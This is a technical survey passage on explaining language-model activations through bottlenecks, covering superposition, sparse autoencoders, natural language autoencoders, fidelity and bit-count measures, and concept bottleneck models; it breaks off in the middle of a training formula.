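# Bottleneck explanations of neural representations: reconstruction fidelity and the number of concepts

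## What it means to explain an activation through a bottleneck

A bottleneck explanation describes a neural network's internal state in a small set of variables that people can read, and includes a test of how much the description preserves. In this test, a second program tries to reconstruct the original state, or the behaviour that follows from it, from the description alone. The variables may be concepts that a person has named, entries in a dictionary that a program has learned, or English sentences. Much of the recent work concerns language models, whose internal states are long lists of unlabelled numbers.

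### The activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tends to follow it with a line ending in "rabbit". A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token position. Earlier work on a smaller Claude model found signs of the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. The activation at the line break should therefore contain something about rabbits, although no number in the vector is labeled "rabbit".

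These vectors have 2,560 numbers each in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, according to *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), and 4,096 each in the activations used by *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods. In most of the studies the vector comes from the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* as the running sum of the outputs of all the network's components up to that point.

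### Neurons, directions and superposition

Such a vector is often hard to interpret one number at a time. In some parts of a network, each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, and researchers call these numbers neurons. A few neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a vision model responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* notes that nobody has found a property common to cats and cars that would explain this. One earlier study, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, counted an average of 3.6 identifiable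 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

There is even less reason to interpret the individual numbers in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If we apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, even though the individual numbers have changed. The same holds for the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything.

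The thought experiment leaves intact the idea that a concept is a direction. In a well-known result on word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage and colleagues generalise this into a formula. If concept *i* has direction *w*ᵢ and is present with strength *f*ᵢ, the activation is approximately the sum *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …, with one term for each concept present. (The literature usually says "feature" instead of "concept".) Reading an activation then means finding the directions and the strengths.

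Explaining an activation is difficult because there may be more concepts than dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent extra concepts, which they call superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept.

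*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of three concepts encoded in two numbers. Each concept has a unit vector in a plane, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero leaves *t*, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this state from one with no concepts present.

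Superposition therefore helps when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues also put two independent yes-or-no concepts on a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each occurs with probability *p*, the total squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for storing only one of them. When *p* is 0.01, sharing the number makes the error fifty times smaller. Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to store five concepts in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the concepts were dense, but arranged all five as a pentagon once each was absent 90% of the time. They add that it is very unclear how far results from toy models carry over to real networks.

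Superposition is also not the only possible source of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular concept directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, though the directions remain perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training to predict text favours a polysemantic neuron. The example has one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

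Neurons may still be more useful than these examples suggest. Arora and colleagues asked how many units of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They kept a chosen set of neurons and replaced the rest with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and learned dictionaries required a similar number of units. This is evidence that a new vocabulary isn't always necessary, but it concerns only how few neurons a task needs, and a neuron in a small set can still respond to several unrelated things.

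### Encoder, code and decoder

In all of these methods, an encoder maps the activation to a code, and a decoder maps the code either back to an activation or directly to a prediction of what the network will do. The researcher then measures fidelity by comparing the result with the original. This can mean computing the distance between the two vectors, or putting the rebuilt vector into the running network and checking whether the network's output changes.

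The code has to be restricted, and this restriction is the bottleneck. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a code as large as the input would let the network simply copy the input, and that a perfect copy explains nothing. The bottleneck works only if everything the decoder receives passes through it. A decoder that also received the original sentence might rebuild the activation well even if the code were worthless.

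Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest instance. It subtracts the mean from a large set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on, keeping the first *k*. The encoder measures a new activation along these *k* directions, which gives a code of *k* numbers. The decoder multiplies each number by its direction, sums the results and adds back the mean. No other linear scheme with *k* numbers has a smaller average squared error on the same data.

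A very short code of this kind can score extremely well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an analysis of 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activations have 768 numbers. In several middle layers, a single principal component explained about 93% of the variance. In untrained copies of the network the figure was 4 to 5%, so training produces the concentration. However, an activation's coordinate along that component probably carries little information about the text. At the last layer, the leading component explained 64% of the variance, but only 6% after the final normalization, a step that rescales each vector. Most likely, much of the variance came from a few enormous entries and had little to do with the content of the articles.

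Nonlinear codes can be just as short. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, that compressed residual-stream vectors to two numbers before reconstructing them. The two numbers traced smooth curves from layer to layer, which reveals something about the transformer's dynamics, but neither number represents a concept.

Principal components are sometimes interpretable. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) took differences between the vectors of paired words in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b and found that the leading component mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. That variable is easy to understand, but it concerns spelling rather than meaning. More often, a concept is spread over many components. When *RAVEL* looked for particular attributes among principal components, the largest set of components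 tried gave the best score for most attributes. PCA chooses directions by variance and forces them to be perpendicular, which rules out the overlapping directions that superposition requires. On an automated measure of interpretability, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rates principal components far below the directions in a learned sparse dictionary.

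### Three readable codes

One remedy is to fix the concepts in advance. A person lists concepts, such as "has a curved beak" for pictures of birds or "is written in French" for text, and the encoder learns from labelled examples to estimate each one. In a concept bottleneck model, the final prediction depends on these estimates alone. Anything the network represents that is not on the list cannot pass through the bottleneck.

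A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of concepts from unlabelled activations. Its dictionary is usually larger than the activation. The one that *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* applies to Gemma 3 4B has 16,384 entries, or latents, for an activation of 2,560 numbers. The autoencoder limits how many latents may be active at once. The motivation, given in *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, is that a whole body of text may span a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence contains only a few. After training, people or language models name the latents by inspecting the inputs that activate them.

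The newest kind of code is ordinary text. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of the activation, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. The description can use any words, but it is limited by how much a few fragments of English can convey about thousands of exact numbers.

### Sufficient explanations and true ones

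A good reconstruction shows that a code contains enough information to rebuild the activation, but not that the code describes the network's state correctly. The two are easy to confuse when the code's variables have names or form sentences. Nobody would confuse them with PCA, because a list of coordinates is not a claim about the network.

According to Šekrst and Geld, the decoder needs only enough information to distinguish this activation from others, much as a shelf mark lets a librarian find a book without knowing what it is about. A description can also be true but too general for good reconstruction. "The text is an English rhyme" is true of the carrot line, but it fits too many other activations to reconstruct any of them well.

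*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well an activation can be identified without a description. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation. A related autoencoder that wrote descriptions reached about 0.8. The high score for the bare text is unsurprising, since the network computes the activation from that text. But a reader can't learn from a quotation which of its properties the network has registered, or what the network will do with them.

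An explanation can also contain a false claim that has almost no effect on the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared explanations with fluent versions in which one claim was false. The false claim increased the angular error of the reconstruction by 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting the explanation of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The scoring model picked the right activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time with the original explanations and 94.9% with the altered ones. The test was small and used a surrogate for the scorer, but the gap between the two angles is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

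The explanation that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained at the line break in the carrot couplet has the same mixture. It repeatedly mentions a rabbit, which fits the coming rhyme, but also a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a request to fix a poem, neither of which is in the prompt. For this reason, the researchers often read such explanations for recurring themes and look for other evidence before they accept a claim.

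Other evidence usually comes from intervention. Šekrst and Geld take as their standard an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal "Texas" concept appeared to become active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters replaced it with a "California" concept, the model answered "Sacramento". If their account of the intermediate step had been wrong, the change it predicted would probably not have appeared. In a similar test on the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation so that the rabbit became a mouse, then added the resulting change to the activation. The rhyme changed accordingly in roughly half of the attempts. This supports the claim about the rabbit but adds no evidence for the rest of the explanation.

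Sparse dictionaries need the same scrutiny, even though they contain no sentences. Šekrst and Geld note that training rewards reconstruction from a few active entries, whether or not those entries are readable. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of the concepts these entries represent or whether the concepts are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar concepts in different models as a sign of some independent existence. Shi and colleagues use "functional substitution" for cases where the network behaves as before when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This does not guarantee what they call "mechanistic faithfulness", which also requires the account to predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

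An explanation can make a claim about the source text or about the network's computation. Anyone who can read the text can check the first kind of claim, but reading the text isn't enough to check the second. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an explanation that says the text is about dogs when it is a baking recipe. The post calls this explanation "implausible" rather than false, because something in the computation might correspond to it, however improbably.

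## Measuring what survives the bottleneck and how narrow it is

A reconstruction can be faithful in three ways: it can lie close to the original vector, leave the network's behaviour unchanged when it replaces that vector, or hold enough information to get a particular task right. A code can do well on one of these and badly on another. The bottleneck's width is also ambiguous, because researchers may count the entries in the dictionary, the variables active for one input, or the bits needed to send the code.

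### Distance between the vectors

The simplest measure is squared error: subtract the reconstruction from the activation, square each difference and add up the squares. The total depends on scale, so that multiplying every activation by ten makes the same relative mistake look a hundred times worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore divide it by the error of a decoder that always outputs the mean activation. One minus this ratio is the fraction of variance explained:

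FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* its reconstruction and *x̄* the mean activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the same formula for reconstructions from text. A decoder that does worse than always predicting the mean has a negative FVE.

Suppose activations vary along four perpendicular directions with variances 8, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 16. A code that keeps the first direction exactly and sets the rest to their averages has an FVE of 8/16, or 0.50. Keeping two directions gives 0.75, and keeping three gives 0.875.

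If we add a fifth direction for a rare concept, which has size 3 in 1% of inputs and is absent from the others, its variance is 3² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.09. A code that preserves everything except this concept still has an FVE of 0.994, whether the concept marks a formatting quirk or the fact that determines the network's answer.

Common but uninformative variation distorts the figure in the other direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits the unexplained variance into two parts. If the leading principal component holds a share *w* of the variance, then

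total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along the component) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere)

Sparse autoencoders rebuild the leading component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the reported error understates the error outside the leading component by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*). In the four-direction example, *w* is one half and the factor is 2. In a middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is about 0.999 and the factor is about 890. Autoencoders on that layer explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the leading component unexplained.

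The choice of tokens can matter as much as the choice of model. Leaving out the first position of each text cut the leading component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. An FVE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which positions it averages over.

Some researchers report cosine similarity, the dot product of the activation and its reconstruction divided by the product of their lengths. It ignores length, so a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is half the correct length scores 1. A large shared mean also inflates it. If the mean activation has length 10 and each activation differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 1, always guessing the mean gives a cosine of 0.995 and an FVE of 0.

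When both vectors have length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so the two measures rank reconstructions identically. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before measuring anything. Gao and colleagues do the same after subtracting from each vector the average of its entries. Scaling stops a few very long vectors from dominating the average error, but it also removes any information in the length, and an FVE for scaled activations isn't comparable with one for raw activations.

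A high score at this level is not evidence that the network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of randomly initialised language models about as well as those of trained ones.

### The network's behaviour

When the reconstruction takes the activation's place in the running network, the usual yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The plainest result is the increase in this loss. Many papers convert it to a percentage, which they call loss recovered:

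loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss after reconstruction) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) both define it this way, up to rearrangement. "Deletion" here means replacing the activation with zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the measure, computing it on 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens each.

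If a model's loss is 3.0 when intact, 11.0 after deletion and 3.2 after reconstruction, the loss recovered is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. But if the loss uses natural logarithms, the rise of 0.2 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 18%. The 97.5% looks good because deletion raised the loss so much. If deletion had raised it only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 90%.

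Gao and colleagues object to the measure because setting the residual stream to zero throws away everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction is a huge improvement on it. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss when they inserted it into GPT-4. But a language model trained from scratch could reach the same loss with only 10% of GPT-4's training compute, which makes the result look much less impressive. Making this comparison requires knowing how loss falls with compute for models of that kind, which outsiders often don't know.

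Loss also depends only on the token that happened to come next. Suppose the intact model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and after reconstruction the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the loss has not changed at all, although the model's second choice has. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects the change because it compares the whole distributions:

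KL = Σ *P*(*t*) log(*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*))

The sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary, where *P* is the original distribution and *Q* is the distribution after reconstruction. In the example, it is about 0.42.

Vector error and behavioural error often decrease together. Gao and colleagues varied dictionary size with the active count fixed and found a smooth power law between squared error and KL divergence. But errors of equal size can affect behaviour by different amounts, depending on their direction. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024), Gurnee found that inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss more than a random perturbation of the same size did. In later experiments, this gap disappeared with a different random baseline, so it may reflect how little an arbitrary direction affects the network rather than a fault specific to the autoencoders.

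Matching behaviour has a blind spot of its own, since the network can reach the same output by another route. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The ordinary kind minimised squared error. An "end-to-end" kind ignored the activation and minimised KL divergence at the output. The third kind also minimised KL divergence, but with a penalty for disturbing the activations in later layers. The researchers picked one of each with similar effects on the loss:

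| What the training preserves | Average active count | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end autoencoder needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one for the same loss. But it reconstructed the activations in later layers much worse, which suggests that the network was producing its usual output by a somewhat different computation. The penalty largely removed this difference in the later layers but required about nine more active latents. So even within one layer of one model, the number of concepts an activation contains depends on what the code has to preserve.

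### Performance on one task

The third level asks only whether the code is good enough for a particular task. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, split a classifier at an intermediate layer. The first part turns an input into an activation and the second part, *h*, turns the activation into a prediction. Each concept is a direction, and its score measures how strongly the activation points that way, with weak scores set to zero. A learned function *g* then maps the concept scores back to an activation, which goes into the unchanged second part *h*. Their completeness score is

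completeness = (accuracy of *h* on *g*'s output − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

for the best available *g*. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they support the classifier's full accuracy.

Yeh and colleagues applied this to a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was about 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two of them responded mostly to negative phrases and two mostly to positive ones. Four concept scores are too few to rebuild an activation in detail, but a high completeness score doesn't require that.

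Completeness is measured for a set of concepts, and dividing it among the members can be difficult. In one of the paper's examples, a model outputs the exclusive-or (XOR) of *m* independent yes-or-no concepts, so its answer depends on whether an odd number of them are present. All *m* concepts together have a completeness of 1. Removing any one drops the score to 0, because the missing concept has a 50% chance of flipping the answer.

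The formula measures agreement with the true labels, so a reconstruction that made as many mistakes as the original classifier, but on different inputs, would score 1 even though its behaviour had changed. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out a simpler version for one yes-or-no concept, with the classifier's own yes-or-no prediction as the target. For example, half of all inputs might have the concept, and the classifier might answer yes for 90% of those and 30% of the rest. The best decoder then guesses yes when the concept is present and no when it is absent, and agrees with the classifier 80% of the time. Swapping the names "present" and "absent" leaves the score at 80%, because the decoder learns from data what each value predicts, so a concept variable can be perfectly complete even if its names are reversed.

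### Counting variables and counting bits

Dictionary size is the number of concept variables available across all inputs. The active count, L0, is the number that are non-zero for one input, usually reported as an average. The nominal dictionary size can be misleading because some entries stop activating during training. Braun and colleagues started each dictionary with 46,080 entries, but only about 26,000, 22,000 and 15,000 still activated after training in the three dictionaries in the table.

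The width of the bottleneck depends on both the number of active latents and the size of the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that it is unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionaries of different sizes, even at the same active count, because choosing the same number of latents from a larger dictionary conveys more information. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. One active latent would then reconstruct any activation perfectly, but the dictionary would reveal no structure in the activations.

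The number of active latents and the size of the dictionary can both be expressed in bits. Suppose 64 latents are active out of 65,536. Listing them one by one takes 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits. But the order of the list doesn't matter, so identifying the set takes only the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets, or about 728 bits. If each active latent also has a strength with 8 bits of precision, the strengths add 512 bits. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 64 latents active would add about 64 bits.

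| Code for one activation | Bits |
|---|---|
| 112 yes-or-no concepts | at most 112 |
| 64 active latents out of 65,536, without strengths | about 728 |
| 64 active latents out of 65,536, with 8-bit strengths | about 1,240 |
| 500 tokens of text, at an assumed 3 bits a token | about 1,500 |

A code of 112 yes-or-no named concepts carries at most 112 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if each concept is present in half the inputs and independent of the others. A concept present in 1% of inputs takes only about 0.08 bits on average, so 112 such concepts would need about 9 bits. Correlations lower the total further, which is why some work on named concepts estimates a number of effective concepts. If the bottleneck instead passes an 8-bit probability for each concept, its capacity rises to 896 bits, and the extra capacity can carry information beyond what the concept names describe.

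The figure for text depends on what the sender and receiver already share. It is three bits per token if both have a language model that gives the actual next token a probability of about one in eight. Without one, each choice from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would take 15.6 bits, and 500 tokens would take about 7,800. In both cases, some of the bits encode grammar and word choice and carry no information about the activation.

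### The trade-off between bits and error

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory asks how few bits can keep the average error below a given limit. In symbols,

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *X̂*), subject to average error ≤ *D*

The minimum is over all ways of producing a reconstruction *X̂* from the original *X*. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The curve of *R* against *D* falls as the permitted error grows, and no code can lie below it.

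The space with variances 8, 4, 2 and 2 shows how this differs from counting variables. If the four coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the curve reaches an FVE of 0.50 at 1.5 bits per activation, 0.75 at 3.5 bits and 0.875 at 5.5 bits (the theory assumes that the sender encodes many activations together). Over this range, halving the error takes two more bits. At 0.50, the ideal code uses one bit for the first direction and half a bit for the second, describing both coarsely. A principal component code reaches the same FVE with only the first direction, but it needs more bits because it sends the coordinate along that direction exactly.

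Researchers who apply this theory to sparse autoencoders usually replace bits with something easier to compute. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use the average number of active latents as the rate. They assume that the sender and receiver agreed on the decoder in advance, so its size doesn't count toward the rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the latents' strengths as the rate.

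Mencattini and colleagues argue that a curve with two axes cannot show whether the latents are interpretable. They consider an idealised case in which concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and every latent stands for a single concept. The average number of active latents plus the average squared error then equals the average number of concepts present, because each concept either has its own active latent or adds one unit of error. A latent that merges two concepts can lower this total, since one active latent can reconstruct both if they always occur together. The best code for a given number of active latents may therefore be one whose latents mix concepts, at least when the concepts often occur together. The theorem about the size of this effect depends on the idealised setting, but even outside that setting, requiring each latent to represent a single concept can never improve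 the best achievable trade-off between active latents and error.

Rate-distortion theory, as used so far, tries to preserve *X* itself. The information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, tries to preserve only what *X* reveals about another variable *Y*. It looks for a code *T* that minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − β *I*(*T*; *Y*)

The first term is the information the code keeps about the input, and the second is the information it has about the target. A larger β puts more weight on predicting the target. If *Y* is whether a film review is positive, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, then *Y* contains one bit of information. An ideal code would discard everything else about the review, including the plot, the actors and the language it was written in.

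Bottleneck methods differ in what they are designed to preserve. Principal component analysis, ordinary sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders preserve the activation. Concept bottleneck models preserve a task label, and the completeness score measures how well a set of concepts does this. The end-to-end autoencoders of Braun and colleagues are in between. They preserve the network's entire output distribution, which contains much more information than one label but may leave out parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

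The two problems can also be nested. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes a network's layer as solving the first by keeping what the task requires within a limited width, and a sparse autoencoder as solving the second by compressing the layer's activation. The autoencoder therefore uses part of its code to represent whatever the layer contains, including anything the task does not use. A comparison of 112 named concepts with 64 latents has to account for this, since the concepts may have to support only one decision.

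### Explanations as short messages

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between sparse autoencoders by description length. They imagine sending activations to a friend by transmitting the decoder once and then a code for each activation. The message length is the number of bits for the decoder plus the bits for all the codes, and with enough activations the codes make up most of it. Among autoencoders that reconstruct equally well, the best is the one with the shortest message. This is the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor.

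For a rough upper bound on the code for one activation, they use

description length ≲ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

where *B* is the number of bits for each strength and *D* is now the dictionary size. The formula makes the trade-off visible. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each active latent takes more bits to name.

Their example is an autoencoder for GPT-2. With about 65 of its 25,000 latents active per token and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but this appears to be a slip. Naming the entry takes about 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 bits for its strength, for a total of 2,006. The printed figure is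 1,999 multiplied by 7. The autoencoder's code is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin.

The comparison with the raw activation is also less favourable than it looks. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the sparse code is lossy, explaining 93% of the variance, while they treat the alternatives as lossless. By rate-distortion theory, an ideal code for 768 numbers with the same 7% error needs at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits, and fewer if the variance is unevenly spread. Most of the apparent saving over the raw activation could therefore come from accepting the error. A sparse code may still be much easier to read, but its length alone doesn't show that its features are the right concepts.

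Their experiment on images is more persuasive because it holds the error fixed. They trained sparse autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and kept those that reached the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents had entries that were small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents had entries that looked like whole digits from the data. The dictionaries in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising only the number of active latents would have favoured the very wide dictionaries, which memorised whole digits.

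Description length also gives a criterion for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept into several narrower ones. Suppose concepts A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three latents that never overlap, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower active count, since it uses one latent where the other uses two. Its description length is the sum of the bits needed for each latent, and that sum depends on how often A and B occur together:

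| A and B occur together in | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 9% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.94 bits | 0.60 bits |

A separate latent for "both" slightly lengthens the message when the concepts are independent, but shortens it considerably when they nearly always occur together, which justifies splitting off the combination. Choosing by the active count would mean splitting in either case.

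A short message can be unreadable, as a compressed file is when opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, "independent additivity": a reader should be able to understand each active variable separately and combine the results. An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets the mathematical half of this requirement, because its decoder multiplies each latent's strength by a fixed vector and adds up the products, but this doesn't guarantee that a person can understand each latent.

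Later work has adopted the idea of explanations as messages more readily than the practice of measuring them in bits. Mencattini and colleagues cite the proposal but count active latents instead. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) does use bits for its mathematical measure of conciseness, but it applies the measure to the latents, while a person reads descriptions of the latents in words. If 64 latents are active and each has a ten-word label, the person has 640 words to read, however few bits it takes to identify the latents.

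### What the decoder contributes

Fidelity and width don't account for the strength of the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the decoder once, so its contribution per activation approaches zero as the number of activations grows. Mencattini and colleagues don't count it at all. Two 1,000-bit codes can therefore look equally good even if one is decoded by a table of directions and the other by a large language model.

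A decoder that has memorised 1,024 activations needs only a 10-bit code to select any of them and reconstruct it perfectly. Almost everything in the reconstruction comes from the decoder's memory. Gao and colleagues' infinitely large dictionary works the same way on a larger scale.

The definition of completeness permits this too, because it takes the best possible *g*. With no limit on *g*, a unique serial number for each input would score at least 1. Yeh and colleagues limited the problem in practice by using a small network with 500 hidden units as *g* and passing its output through the original classifier's remaining layers. Training a new network to predict the label directly from the concepts would have made the score less informative about the classifier they wanted to explain. A concept set's score still depends partly on what those 500 units can compute from it.

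Natural language autoencoders have the strongest decoders of the three kinds. The reconstructor of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts as a copy of the target model's layers, up to the one that produced the activation, with a learned linear map on top. The copied layers contain information about English and much else, as well as the computations that the target model uses to turn text into activations. If an explanation mentions a nursery rhyme, the reconstructor can supply what usually goes with nursery rhymes, such as short lines and animals, even if the explanation doesn't mention them.

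The decoder's knowledge can't produce a good score by itself. If the decoder receives the same code every time, it can do no better than output the mean activation, which gives an FVE of 0. But a strong decoder can reconstruct more of the activation from each bit of the code. The FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached with text therefore depends on both the explanations and the reconstructor, and there is no unique way to divide the score between them.

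Controlled comparisons can help separate what the code contributes from what the decoder contributes. One way to test the code is to change it while keeping the same type of decoder, as in the earlier comparison of a description with the last 12 tokens of the source text. Weakening the decoder while keeping the code fixed shows how much the reconstruction depends on knowledge from outside the code. With a sparse autoencoder, one can also read off the exact vector that each latent adds. A language model's response to a phrase depends on the rest of the text, so measuring what one claim contributes requires an experiment that removes or changes it.

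## Bottlenecks made of named concepts

When a person writes the list of concepts, the intended meaning of each variable is clear from the start. The network still has to learn to estimate the concepts, and its estimates can contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Much of the research on these models since 2020 concerns that extra information.

### Concepts first, then the label

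Suppose a network grades a knee X-ray as severe arthritis, and a radiologist wants to know whether the grade would change if there were no bone spur. A network that goes straight from pixels to a grade has no variable for bone spurs that the radiologist could change. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) therefore returned to the older idea of predicting concepts before the label, and called the result a concept bottleneck model (CBM). One function, *g*, estimates the concepts from the image *x*, and a second, *f*, predicts the label from those estimates, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)).

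Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts, including bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space, each graded on an ordered scale. The label was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of osteoarthritis. The second used photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

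On both tasks, the CBMs were competitive with networks without a bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) later reported a similar comparison on the birds. An ordinary network identified the species correctly 77.4% of the time, and a CBM given only 12 of the 27 groups of attributes did so 77.6% of the time. Either 12 groups are enough to tell 200 species apart, or the CBM's predictions used information besides the listed concepts.

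There are three ways to train the two functions, which Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, write out as formulas. In independent training, *g* learns to estimate the concepts from images, and *f* separately learns to predict the label from the true concept values. Sequential training keeps the same *g* but fits *f* to *g*'s estimates. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

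label loss + λ × concept loss

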